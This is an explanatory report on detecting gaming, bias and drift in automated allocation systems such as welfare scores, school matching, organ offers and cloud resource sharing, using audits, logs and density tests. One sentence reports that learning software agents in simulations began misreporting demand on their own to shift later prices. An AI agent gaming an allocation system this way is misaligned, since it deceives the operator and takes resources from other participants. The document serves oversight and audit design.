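# Detecting gaming, bias and drift in running automated allocation systems

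## What allocation systems do and how they go wrong

An automated allocation system is software that uses a rule or model to decide who receives a scarce good or in what order. Governments use such systems to award welfare benefits and fill school places, transplant networks use them to offer donor organs, and data centres use them to divide computing time. The operator is the body that runs the system and is accountable for it. A participant is anyone or anything whose reports or actions feed into the system, such as an applicant, a hospital or a bidding program. Operators can rarely observe what they want the allocation to depend on, such as poverty, medical urgency or real need for a processor, so they rely on reports and records instead. Many failures occur because these do not match the participants' actual circumstances.

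### Three kinds of system

The simplest allocation systems compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. In Colombia's welfare system, for example, only households whose poverty score falls below the cut-off get the benefit. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this a filter, which applies a yes-or-no test to every candidate and keeps all those that pass. No candidate's result depends on who else applied. A household's potential gain from a false report depends mostly on how far its true score is from the cut-off.

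A ranked-list system puts participants in order and allocates the good from the top down until none is left. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) describes an example in Denmark, where a ministry handles all applications to higher education centrally and the default route ranks applicants by their high-school grades. The American system for donor lungs also ranks patients, using medical data. The cut-off falls wherever the supply runs out, not at a fixed threshold, so anyone who moves up the list through a false report can displace someone who would otherwise have received the good.

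Matching mechanisms and auctions also use participants' stated preferences. The standard rule for school places, deferred acceptance, runs in rounds. Each student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. A school may later drop a student if a higher-priority one applies. The rounds stop when no rejected student has a school left to try. The textbook auction design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. With one item for sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

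### Gaming, bias and drift

Gaming means changing the information a system uses to get a better allocation, without becoming more entitled to it. For example, Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing the system* that after a reform gave home addresses more weight in Danish high school admissions, address changes before the application deadline more than doubled. The increase occurred only where a new address could help an applicant a lot. When Copenhagen began to require further proof of residence, the increase there almost disappeared. Families who had really moved could have provided that proof, so most of the extra address changes were probably made without an actual move.

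Bias is a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups that the system's purpose does not justify. Amazon built a program to screen job applicants' CVs and trained it on the company's own hiring history, which favoured men, so the program put women at a disadvantage. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) discuss this case in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* and warn that an average error rate can hide differences between groups. A system that is wrong 10% of the time overall may be wrong 3% of the time for one group and 35% of the time for another, if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the applicants.

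Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that can make the system perform worse. For example, a welfare score might count a mobile phone as a sign of comfort because few poor households own one. If nearly everyone owns one ten years later, the same formula will turn away households as poor as those it used to admit, even though nobody has lied or changed the software.

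Gaming, bias and drift are hard to tell apart in the data. A jump in applicants who live near a popular school could be due to fraud or a new housing estate. One problem can also cause another. In Denmark, applicants from the upper half of the local income distribution increased their address changes by more than 160%, and this gaming biased admissions against poorer families.

### Responses that are not gaming

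People who learn how a system works will change what they do, and much of that change is harmless or beneficial. Cofone and Strandburg classify these changes by their effect on whether the decision is correct. An applicant who invents work experience is gaming the system, because the lie turns a correct refusal into an undeserved interview. One who takes a course in the software the job requires also avoids a correct refusal, but she deserves the interview because she now has the skill. If the program wrongly marks women down, a woman who removes signs of her gender from her CV corrects its error and gets an interview she deserves.

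All of these applicants edited the same document and got better results. They differ in the ground truth, which is the fact the system tries to estimate, as established by an independent check. A detector that looks only for changed inputs followed by improved results will flag honest applicants as well as dishonest ones.

Cofone and Strandburg give four conditions that must all hold before disclosing how a system works creates a serious risk of gaming:

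- The system relies on a loose stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- Participants can change the feature in question.
- The change costs them less than it brings.
- The change leaves their true entitlement where it was.

Their example is a charity that wants staff who are devoted to community service. If it hires on the basis of a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, anyone can fake that devotion in a weekend or two. If it requires ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone who lacks the devotion will bother. The feature that is harder to game is usually also more accurate, but an accurate feature can be easy to game when its link to the truth is accidental. For example, presence at a gang's hideout identifies members almost perfectly until they learn that the police know about it and move elsewhere.

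When a system is very inaccurate, so many of its refusals are wrong that a participant who works around it may well be correcting a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg add that operators still have a motive to allege gaming, because it gives them a respectable reason to keep a poor system secret. Anyone judging such a claim should first ask for the system's error rates.

### What one false number can buy

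*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) gives an example in which two users share a computer with one unit of processor and one unit of memory. For each unit of work, user 1 needs 1 of processor and 1/2 of memory, and user 2 needs 3/5 of processor and 1 of memory. Extra memory is useless to either user without processor to match, so a user's utility is the amount of work it can run. The rule maximizes total utility among fair allocations, meaning those in which each user does at least as well as under an equal split and neither would prefer the other's bundle.

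If x is user 1's utility and y is user 2's, the processor limit is x + (3/5)y ≤ 1 and the memory limit is (1/2)x + y ≤ 1. The best fair allocation uses up both resources, which gives x = 4/7 and y = 5/7, a total utility of 9/7.

Now user 1 claims to need 3/5 of memory instead of 1/2. The memory limit becomes (3/5)x + y ≤ 1, and the rule sets both x and y to 5/8. User 1 receives 5/8 of the processor and 3/8 of the memory, which raises its true utility from 4/7 (about 0.571) to 5/8 (0.625). User 2's utility drops from 5/7 (0.714) to 5/8, and the total drops from 9/7 to 5/4.

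User 1 got more processor by falsely claiming to need more memory. The claim left less memory for user 2, who could then run less work and needed less processor, and the freed processor went to user 1. User 1 can use only 5/16 of the memory, so 1/16 sits idle. An operator could notice the idle memory by recording what users consume, but not by recording only what they request.

Lou and Luo's own rule, Corrected Resource Balancing, removes the incentive to lie. It gives both users 5/8 when they report honestly, and the same false claim then gets user 1 some spare memory but no extra work done. Total utility in this example is 5/4 instead of 9/7, a loss of just under 3%. With two resources, the worst-case loss shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows, but with three or more it does not. Lou and Luo prove that if a rule removes the gain from lying and gives everyone at least the value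 of an equal split, it cannot guarantee more than 1/m of the best fair total, where m is the number of resources. For a system dividing processor, memory and bandwidth, that limit is a third. An operator with three or more resources to divide might therefore reasonably use a rule that users can game, and monitor it for gaming.

### What strategy-proofness leaves open

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by misstating its preferences or needs, whatever the others report. Corrected Resource Balancing is strategy-proof, as are deferred acceptance for students' lists of schools and VCG auctions for bids. An operator can stop worrying about participants who act alone to falsify those particular reports, but strategy-proofness doesn't rule out collusion or false reports of other information.

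Strategy-proofness does not cover the facts that set a student's priority. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues call a mechanism deception-proof if no student can gain by manipulating those facts, and they prove that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof but not deception-proof. In their example, two students compete for one seat. The student with the weaker claim can overtake the other by giving a false address, and she does so because she gains more from the seat than she loses by lying. A better matching rule would not help as long as the software accepts addresses without checking them.

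A false claim at one school can also affect who gets a place at another. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two schools, A and B, with one seat each, and three students, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana and Ben both want A first and B second, while Cleo wants only B. Ana has priority over Ben at A, and the priority order at B is Ben, Cleo, Ana. If everyone is honest, Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Cleo gets nothing. If Ben falsely claims a special priority at A, he takes that seat. Cleo, who knows nothing about the lie, then gets B ahead of Ana, who is left without a place. Discovering a lie late may not undo the harm. The paper reports that false income claims in Ahmedabad led to cancelled school admissions, and that the press then questioned how the vacancies would be filled.

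Collusion is the other large gap, because strategy-proofness concerns one participant at a time. For example, suppose two partners in a single-item VCG auction value the item at 10 and 9, and an outsider values it at 4. If everyone bids honestly, the first partner wins and pays 9. If the second partner bids zero instead, the first pays 4, and the partners can share the 5 they saved. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove that when many identical items are sold, each colluder likewise bids either its true value or zero. This collusion doesn't hurt the outsiders, but it can reduce the seller's revenue and the total value that the auction delivers.

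We also can't infer much about what a group can gain by lying from limits on what one participant can gain. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) compares three well-known rules for dividing goods under which a participant who misreports alone can at most double its utility. It finds that the rules differ in how much participants can gain by misreporting together.

Participants can also game a system across repeated rounds. An operator that repeatedly allocates the same kind of good, such as GPUs or ventilators, may adjust its internal prices in response to recent demand. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, show that participants can inflate or withhold demand now to change those prices later. They can do this even if the payment rule makes honesty the best strategy within a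 single round. In the paper's simulations, learning software agents began to misreport on their own.

### Caught, missed, false alarm, correctly quiet

Because design leaves these gaps, operators add a monitor, which is a procedure, usually software, that watches the allocation system and raises alarms. Each case has four possible results, shown here for an invented monitor and 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain a false claim.

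| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False claim (100) | Caught: 90 | Missed: 10 |
| Honest claim (9,900) | False alarm: 495 | Correctly quiet: 9,405 |

The detection rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 90%. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and this monitor raises one for 5% of honest applicants. Because honest applicants outnumber the others 99 to 1, 495 of its 585 alarms are false, or about 85%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were false, 82% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. At the original 1%, it would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred honest applicants for even half of its alarms to be correct.

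The Danish address data show that, on average, about 0.6% of applicants would have changed address near the deadline anyway, and that the new incentive added roughly another 0.6%. An operator who flagged every late move would therefore wrongly flag only about 0.6% of applicants, but about half of those flagged would be families who had moved for ordinary reasons. The share of false alarms can be much higher. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that between 99.4% and 99.9% of the alarms from PredPol, a program that forecasts crime for police departments, were false, depending on the type of crime. They blame incentives, since police departments complain when the program misses a crime but the people it wrongly flags have no say.

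The number of false alarms an operator should tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. An operator should tolerate quite a few if an alarm only sends a clerk to check an address, but far fewer if it stops a family's food benefit, since wrongly refusing a family in need almost certainly does more harm than wrongly paying one that is not. Kudva and colleagues similarly conclude that, in an auction that treats suspected colluders differently, wrongly flagging an honest bidder does more damage than missing a colluder.

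Investigators who follow up the alarms will eventually learn how many were false. They will not find the 10 missed cases this way, because those cases raised no alarm and look like the 9,405 honest ones that also raised none. An operator therefore cannot work out the detection rate from the alarm log alone.

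## What to record and check at random before looking for problems

To find the missed cases, an operator has to check some applications that raised no alarm and know what the system did with them. Every detection test therefore needs a log of what happened to every case, a baseline from before launch, and a source of ground truth that does not depend on the system's own data. An operator that starts without a log or a baseline cannot create one later.

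### The log

| What to record | What it lets someone do later |
|---|---|
| Inputs as submitted, and every later edit with its time | See who changed an answer, and when |
| The version of the rule, model and cut-off in force | Separate a software change from a change in the applicants |
| Every participant's score and rank, including those who got nothing | Work out who would have won under another rule |
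| Every offer, with its time, recipient and answer | See who really had a chance to accept |
| Every refusal, with a coded reason | Draw a random sample of refusals |
| Every override, with the system's original output | Separate the software's errors from the staff's |
| Why a case was audited, and how likely it was to be chosen | Turn audit results into an estimate for all cases |

A matching mechanism also needs a record of the lottery numbers that break ties, so an investigator can rerun the whole allocation and get the same result. Without a rerun, it is very hard to identify the student who lost a place at one school because of a false claim at another.

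### What an unrecorded organ offer costs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) oversees a system that ranks patients for each donor organ. An organ procurement organization, which recovers organs from donors, makes offers in the order of this list, called the match run, and records the responses. Until 2026, the network had no standard definition of an offer. According to the April 2026 board summary (OPTN, 2026), people recorded offers inconsistently, and the network consistently tracked only the organs that surgeons transplanted.

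Procurement organizations sometimes skip patients on the list, and one defence of the practice is that it saves organs that would otherwise go to waste. Testing that defence requires comparing the organs allocated this way that reached a patient with those that did not. In a June 2025 letter, OPTN (2025) conceded that it had no way to capture all the offers and acceptances that never led to a transplant, so it remained unclear whether skipping patients saves organs.

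The reasons for skipping a patient were also hard to use. Staff often chose the code "Other, specify", then typed a reason that another code already covered. Three more codes required a written justification, which is difficult to analyse across thousands of cases, and staff disagreed about which of the three applied. An operator can spot this problem early by counting how often each office uses the catch-all code.

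Some entries were wrong because staff had changed them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, learned of a practice called an open offer, in which a transplant program accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. HRSA (2025) found that the procurement organization typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The final data kept only the latest answer, so they showed a refusal that never happened and hid the program's decision to redirect the organ. Anyone using those data to study which patients get passed over would reach the wrong conclusion. The raw data still held the earlier answers, so HRSA could also find other suspicious changes, such as a "no" that later became a "yes". A log should add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting the old ones.

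The draft definition that the board discussed in January, summarized in OPTN (2026), deals with most of these faults. A valid offer must go through the network's electronic systems, name a specific donor and candidate, carry a time stamp and be fully auditable, so a phone call to a surgeon would not be enough. Progress has been slow, though. According to the August agenda, OPTN (2026), the board is still preparing to vote on whether to send the offer policy out for public comment.

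### The baseline

If the new definition takes effect, the number of recorded offers may jump even if nobody allocates organs differently. A baseline must therefore include the recording rules as well as the numbers. An operator that changes a definition should record cases under both the old and new definitions for a while.

The baseline should include the spread of each input, the share of each group that gets the good, and the old procedure's error rate, measured by audit. If applications follow a yearly cycle, the baseline should cover at least a full year.

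Even good before-and-after figures do not show what caused a change. The organ network reports on each new allocation policy 6, 12 and 18 months after it starts, and then annually. After it changed the rule for lungs in March 2023, deaths on the waiting list fell, transplant rates rose and lungs travelled further. MITRE's *Final Evaluation Framework and Methodology* (2025), which the US health department commissioned, recommends adjusting such comparisons for other influences and studying how different hospitals and procurement organizations apply a policy. A stronger baseline includes people the change should not affect. The Danish address study had such a group, because a new address could help only some of the applicants.

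### Why wrongful refusals stay invisible

In many systems, the operator learns whether a decision was right only if the person received what was being allocated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model tries to predict. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives hiring and lending as examples. A lender finds out whether someone can repay only by granting the loan.

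Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and its model approves 400, of whom 380 repay. The lender sees that 95% of its approvals were right. If 240 of the 600 people it refused would also have repaid, the model turned away 39% of the 620 good borrowers. The lender has no record of this, because someone without a loan can't repay or default.

Now the lender raises its cut-off and approves only 300 people, of whom 291 repay. The success rate it can see rises to 97%, but the number of good borrowers it refuses also rises, from 240 to 329. Training a new model on the approved loans is unlikely to correct this. If the old model underrated people who are paid in cash, few of them will be among the approved loans, so the new model will have little evidence that they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues show mathematically that naive ways of handling missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness.

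Statistical methods can recover part of what is missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies what an analyst can conclude about fairness and accuracy from selected cases alone. Without assumptions about how the selection worked, the answer is generally a range, which can be very wide. In the lender's first year, the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 38%, if every refused applicant would have defaulted, to 98%, if none would have.

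Liu and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that, among applicants with the same recorded data, approval did not depend on anything else that affects repayment. A loan officer who acts on an unrecorded impression from an interview breaks that assumption. A strict cut-off creates a separate problem by leaving no approved applicants with low scores to compare with the refused ones.

### Auditing refusals at random

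Some facts about a person don't depend on whether they receive the good being allocated. For example, an investigator can establish a family's income last year even if the system refused the family. The best way to establish such facts is a random audit, a full check of cases drawn by chance, regardless of the system's decision or the monitor's findings.

The most developed example of random checking is in American unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how each state draws random cases every week and has trained investigators reconstruct them. The database holds about 110 items per case. For 15 of these, investigators enter both the agency's original value and the value they found. For each error, they also record the cause, who was responsible and what the agency had already done about it.

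The program has published data on paid claims since 1988 but began auditing denials only in August 2001. In 1998 it could not estimate all underpayments because it sampled only payments, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program (CY 1998)*. For 13 years, a good random audit could detect overpayments and underpayments to people who were paid, but could not detect wrongful denials.

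Auditing denials has proved important. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, for denials based on insufficient past wages or hours, the national figure was 11.3%, while Georgia's was 34.8%. The recorded causes help explain the difference, since wrong wage data accounted for 98% of Georgia's errors in this type of denial. Wage figures were correct in only half of Georgia's paid claims. An auditor who only compared each decision with the agency's wage database would have missed these errors, so the correct wages have to come from another source, such as the worker's payslips or a call to the employer.

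Audits have their own gaps. In the 2024 report, investigators completed about 98% of the sampled cases, but they did not interview the claimant in 56% of wage-based denials, compared with 19% of paid claims. They also examine only the state's reason for denying the claim. During the pandemic, the audits of denials produced no data for 2021, so the improper rate for wage-based denials is known for 2020 (17.7%) and 2022 (8.5%) but not for the year between.

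The main ethical objection is that audits burden people who have done nothing suspicious. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns claimants that failing to respond fully can interrupt their benefits, so an audit meant to measure wrongful refusals could cause one. An operator can avoid most of this harm by continuing to pay while it investigates and by treating a failure to respond as missing data, not as proof of a false claim.

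### Lotteries and shadow running

No investigator can establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, or how long a patient would have lived with an organ she never received. To learn how such people fare, the operator has to approve some whom its rule would refuse. The least disruptive way is to hold a lottery near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50 points, for example, everyone who scores between 48 and 52 could enter a draw, and the operator could then compare the outcomes of similar people above and below the cut-off.

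The objection to a lottery near the cut-off is that some people with higher scores lose out to people with lower ones. This is easy to answer if a two-point difference is smaller than the error in the score and the good is a loan or a training place. It is much harder to answer for a donor organ, because the person who loses may die. A narrow lottery also yields no information about people far below the cut-off, whose scores may include the worst mistakes. Many school systems already break ties by lottery, and they can learn from those draws simply by keeping the lottery numbers.

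*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats the same problem as an investment. In IBM Research's (2021) version, accepting someone who succeeds is worth 1 − c, accepting someone who fails is worth −c, and refusing is worth nothing. If the operator knew that an applicant would succeed with probability p, the expected value of accepting would be p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c, so it should accept whenever p is above c. While it is still uncertain about p, it should also accept some people whose estimated p is slightly below c, because their outcomes will improve later decisions. The best policy therefore starts with a lenient cut-off and tightens it as outcomes come in. This is efficient, but it means that two equally qualified people can get different answers because one applied later.

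In shadow running, the operator feeds live cases to a new rule and logs its decisions but continues to act on the old rule's, which avoids experimenting on participants. This can reveal software faults and show which groups would gain or lose under the new rule. It also reduces the number of audits needed to compare the two rules' error rates. When both rules give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the operator needs to check only a random sample of the cases on which they disagree.

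But a shadow run produces no new outcomes for people whom the live rule refused. It also cannot show how participants will respond to the new rule, because they have no reason to game a rule that decides nothing. If the Danish authorities had run their new admissions rule in shadow, families would have had no reason to register false addresses. A shadow run can also leave the operator with a list of people whom the live rule probably refused by mistake, and leaving those refusals in place until the trial ends is hard to justify.

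### How many random audits are enough

For a simple random sample, the number of audits needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 7,300. The total number of cases hardly matters unless it is small. An operator with a million cases needs to check about 1,820, and one with 10,000 needs to check about 1,540.

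These numbers apply to each group the operator wants to measure separately, so comparing five regions with the same precision takes about 9,100 audits. American states do far fewer. The U.S. Department of Labor sets the yearly sample of paid claims at 360 in the ten smallest states and 480 elsewhere, and states audit about 150 denials of each of three types. With 150 audits, the margin around a 5% error rate is about 3.5 percentage points. Georgia's figure of 34.8% came from 146 cases, which puts the true rate between about 27% and 43%. That range is narrow enough to conclude that Georgia did worse than the country as a whole, but too wide to detect a modest improvement the next year.

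Rare problems are even harder to measure with random audits. In the earlier example with 10,000 applications, the monitor missed 10 false claims among the 9,415 that raised no alarm. If the operator audits 1,825 of those at random, it will find about two false claims on average. Each one represents about 5.2 cases (9,415 / 1,825), so the operator would estimate that the monitor missed about 10. With the 90 caught, that gives the correct detection rate of 90%. But the operator has about a 12% chance of finding none, which would give an estimate of 100%, and about an 8% chance of finding four, which would give an estimate of 81%. For rare faults, operators therefore supplement random audits with planted cases, which are fabricated with a known fault.

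### Checking the claims that can change the result

Most operators lack the resources to check everything, and in school admissions many claims make no difference to who gets a seat. Suppose a school has two seats and three applicants, who would rank in the order Gus, Hana, Ivo without any priority claims. Gus claims a priority, Ivo claims a stronger one and Hana claims none. Gus gets a seat whether or not his claim is true, because only Ivo can overtake him. Ivo gets a seat only if his claim is true, so his is the only claim the school needs to check.

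Bansal and colleagues call a claim like Ivo's pivotal: there is some way the other unchecked claims could turn out under which this one decides who gets in. For a school with q seats, they prove that a student's claim is pivotal exactly when three conditions hold:

- Fewer than q students are already known to outrank her even if her claim is true.
- At least q students could outrank her if it is false.
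- At least one student could outrank her only if it is false.

The school checks one pivotal claim, works out again which claims are pivotal, and repeats this until none are left. If schools do this in every round of deferred acceptance, each student gets the same place as if officials had checked every claim in advance. Schools should start with the strongest claims, since confirming those can settle the weaker ones. If all the claims are true, no other order of checking pivotal claims reaches a given decision with fewer checks.

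Bansal and colleagues simulated 300 markets, each with 1,000 students and 50 schools of 20 seats. Checking every claim took 4,214 checks on average. Checking a claim only once the student applied to the school in question reduced that to 1,577, and checking only pivotal claims reduced it to 1,000. When 30% of the claims were false, checking only pivotal claims took 1,142 checks.

Running the match first and then checking only the students who got places took even fewer checks, 803, but this method can miss a lie that changed the result. Suppose schools A and B have one seat each. Dina prefers A to B, Fay prefers B to A, and Eli wants only A. Eli falsely claims priority at A and takes the seat from Dina. Dina then applies to B, where she outranks Fay. Fay applies to A, where she has a genuine priority higher than the one Eli claimed, so Eli loses the seat. Dina and Fay each end up with their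 second choice, and officials who check only the placed students find nothing wrong, because Eli has no place. Such cases seem to be rare. Bansal and colleagues falsified, one at a time, 12,500 pivotal claims that students had not used for their final place. Of these, 37 changed the result, each affecting about four students.

The method assumes that checks are never wrong and all cost the same. It also doesn't account for a fixed budget, so it doesn't show which claims to check when an office has money for 600 checks but faces 1,000 pivotal claims. It doesn't measure how common false claims are, either. Pivotal claims come from students near the margin, who have the most to gain from lying, so these claims may be false much more often than claims overall.

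### What a random share restores

Operators with small budgets often check only the cases that look riskiest. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind for organizations that train a shared model without pooling their data. The rule directs audits to the participants with the most scope for manipulation, and guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best result possible with the same budget. But such a guarantee depends on accurate estimates of who can manipulate what.

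Purely risk-based checking recreates the selective labels problem inside the monitor, because the operator learns the truth only about cases that its risk score flagged and then uses those cases to update the score. If participants invent a kind of false claim that scores low, no one checks it, so it never enters the data and continues to score low. The operator may still find plenty of familiar fraud and conclude that its monitor works well. Risk-based checking can also seem to confirm a score that wrongly treats a group as suspicious, because investigators check the group's members more often and so find more errors among them.

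Setting aside some checks for randomly chosen cases breaks this loop. Suppose an operator can make 2,000 checks and uses 200 of them on cases drawn at random from those with low risk scores. If a new kind of false claim makes up 2% of these cases, the random checks will find four on average, and the chance of finding none is under 2%. If it makes up only 0.2%, the chance of finding none is 67%, so 200 checks are too few to reliably detect a kind this rare.

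Checking a small random share of claims is a poor deterrent. If a participant has a 2% chance of being checked and loses the good when caught, a further penalty must exceed 49 times the good's value before lying leaves them worse off on average. Targeted checks can deter at much lower penalties because they fall more heavily on the claims most likely to be false. Random checks measure what the targeted ones miss, but only if the operator keeps the two sets of results separate or weights each case by its chance of selection. If the operator pools them unweighted, the 1,800 targeted checks will outweigh the 200 random ones, and the combined error rate will mostly reflect which claims the operator chose to target.

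## Finding falsified inputs near an eligibility cut-off

Random audits measure how common false claims are, but each one takes an investigator's time. If a system uses a fixed cut-off, an operator can also look for falsified inputs in the scores it already holds. A false report helps a household only if its score ends up on the eligible side, and a small lie is usually easier to get away with than a large one. False scores therefore tend to cluster just past the cut-off.

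### Counting cases on either side

Suppose a benefit goes to households with a poverty score below 50. The operator finds 640 households within two points below the cut-off and 480 within two points above it. If nobody manipulates the scores, a household this close to the cut-off should be about as likely to fall on one side as on the other. To see how unusual the gap is, the operator divides it by the square root of the total:

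z = (640 − 480) / √(640 + 480) ≈ 4.8.

A z of 4.8 means the gap is 4.8 times as large as the typical chance difference. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a million tries.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how many scores are false. If 80 households moved from just above the cut-off to just below it, each side originally had 560, and 80 of the 640 scores now just below it (12.5%) are false. If the false scores all came from households much further up, about 480 of the 640 are honest and 25% are false. Either way, at least three-quarters of the households just below the cut-off are probably honest, so the operator has good reason to audit that group but not to refuse everyone in it.

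This simple count can also raise a false alarm when the number of households rises or falls steadily with the score. In both columns below, the counts add up to 640 on one side of the cut-off and 480 on the other, so both give a z of 4.8.

| Score | Steady slope | Jump at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 49 | 340 | 320 |
| 49 to 50 | 300 | 320 |
| 50 to 51 | 260 | 240 |
| 51 to 52 | 220 | 240 |

In the first column, the number falls by 40 with every point, including at 50. Only the second column suggests manipulation. Narrower windows reduce the problem but leave fewer cases to count.

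### Allowing for the slope

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposed a test that allows for the slope. McCrary introduces it with a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to those in room A and a placebo to those in room B. If some patients in room B find out, they will walk over to room A, and the doctor could discover this by noticing that room A is crowded.

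The test measures crowding by the density, which is the share of cases per point of score. It has two steps:

1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the cut-off.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the tops of the bars, giving the most weight to those nearest the cut-off, and extend the line to the cut-off.

The two lines reach the cut-off at heights f₋ (from below) and f₊ (from above), and the test statistic is θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋. In the table's first column, both heights are 280, so θ = 0. In the second, f₋ is 320 and f₊ is 240, so θ = ln(240/320) ≈ −0.29.

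McCrary shows that the standard error of θ is approximately

√[ (4.8 / nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ],

where n is the number of cases and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the cut-off within which bars count. Suppose the bandwidth is 5 points and each point near the cut-off holds 2% of applicants. With 50,000 applicants, the standard error is 0.044, so the test can pick up a difference in density of about 9%. With 1,000 applicants it is 0.31, and one side would have to be over 80% denser than the other.

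McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote in the United States. He found no significant jump at the winning line in elections to the House of Representatives, where thousands of voters would have to coordinate to push a candidate just past it. In votes by the House's own members, the density just above 50% was about 1.7 times the density just below, and a bill was 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two. Members can produce this pattern without fraud, because they know how their colleagues will vote, trade favours and tend to bring bills to the floor when they expect a narrow win. A jump is evidence that somebody could control which side of the line a case fell on, but an investigator still has to find out how.

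If the bandwidth is too wide, a straight line fits a curved distribution badly and can create a jump where none exists. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, developed a version of the test that doesn't use a histogram. They fit a curve to the cumulative share of cases at or below each score, and the slope of that curve at the cut-off gives the density. To correct for the bias, they choose the bandwidth for one curve and then use it to fit a more flexible one. In data on 1,390 Senate elections, the evidence of manipulation was close to significant without the correction (p = 0.10) but not with it (p = 0.38).

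In their simulations, each with 1,000 cases, the correction reduced false alarms but made real drops in density harder to detect. With the bandwidth that is best for estimating the density, the uncorrected test raised a false alarm in over 20% of runs in one set-up, instead of the intended 5%. The corrected test stayed close to 5%. But it detected a drop of half at the cut-off in fewer than half of the runs, and a drop of a fifth in only about 12%.

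If the test finds nothing at a small local office, the operator can't conclude that the office is honest. Positive results may also be false alarms. An operator that runs the test separately in 785 municipalities at the usual 5% level should expect about 39 positive results even if every municipality is honest.

### The Colombian poverty score

The best-documented case of a jump at a cut-off comes from Colombia's welfare system. In the 1990s the government began a Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that computed the score, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho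 and Conover, 2010) analysed records of about 18 million urban residents, collected between 1994 and 2003.

The score adds up points for answers about schooling, housing, work, income and utilities. Camacho and Conover print the full list of weights in their web appendix. For example, a cement floor adds 3.6967 points and a dirt floor adds none. Someone who knows the weights can see that recording a cement floor as dirt would lower a family's score from 50 to 46.3 and make the family eligible.

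Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1994 to 1997, the estimated jump at the cut-off of 47 was at most 0.08 and never statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, grew to 1.68 by 2001, and was still 1.55 in 2003.

Local politicians had used the census differently before then. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections, most clearly in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. After 1998 these spikes disappeared and the jump at the cut-off appeared. To an operator monitoring only the number of interviews, the problem would have seemed to go away just as the falsification began.

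The timing is strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In the same years, families were gradually learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so demand for false scores probably rose at about the time they became easier to produce. It is also unclear exactly when each municipality got the formula. An operator can make this kind of comparison more reliable by recording who received a rule and when. If it releases the rule to some offices earlier than others, and a jump appears in each office after its release, the jump would be much harder to explain in any other way.

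### Recomputed scores and repeated answers

A jump at the cut-off doesn't show who changed the scores. A family may have lied, an interviewer may have recorded a different answer, or an official may have altered the file afterwards. Camacho and Conover ran two further checks to narrow down the source. Any operator that has kept the original answers can run both.

First, they recomputed each score from the recorded answers. The recorded and recomputed scores mostly matched, and the recomputed ones had the same jump at 47. If officials had typed a lower total over the true one, the two scores would have differed and the jump would have disappeared from the recomputed ones. The housing, utilities and education parts matched for at least 97% of households. The demographic part did not match for 11%, but most of those differences came from the minimum wage figure, which a clerk had to type into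 the software and could have got wrong by accident. Most of the falsification must therefore have happened in the answers themselves.

The check found some crude cases. Four municipalities in one region had recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, since nearly all its weights have four decimal places. These scores averaged 20 and were all below the cut-off. Another 14,354 families, mostly in eight municipalities and after 1998, had a score of exactly zero, which is possible only for a family with the lowest answer to every question.

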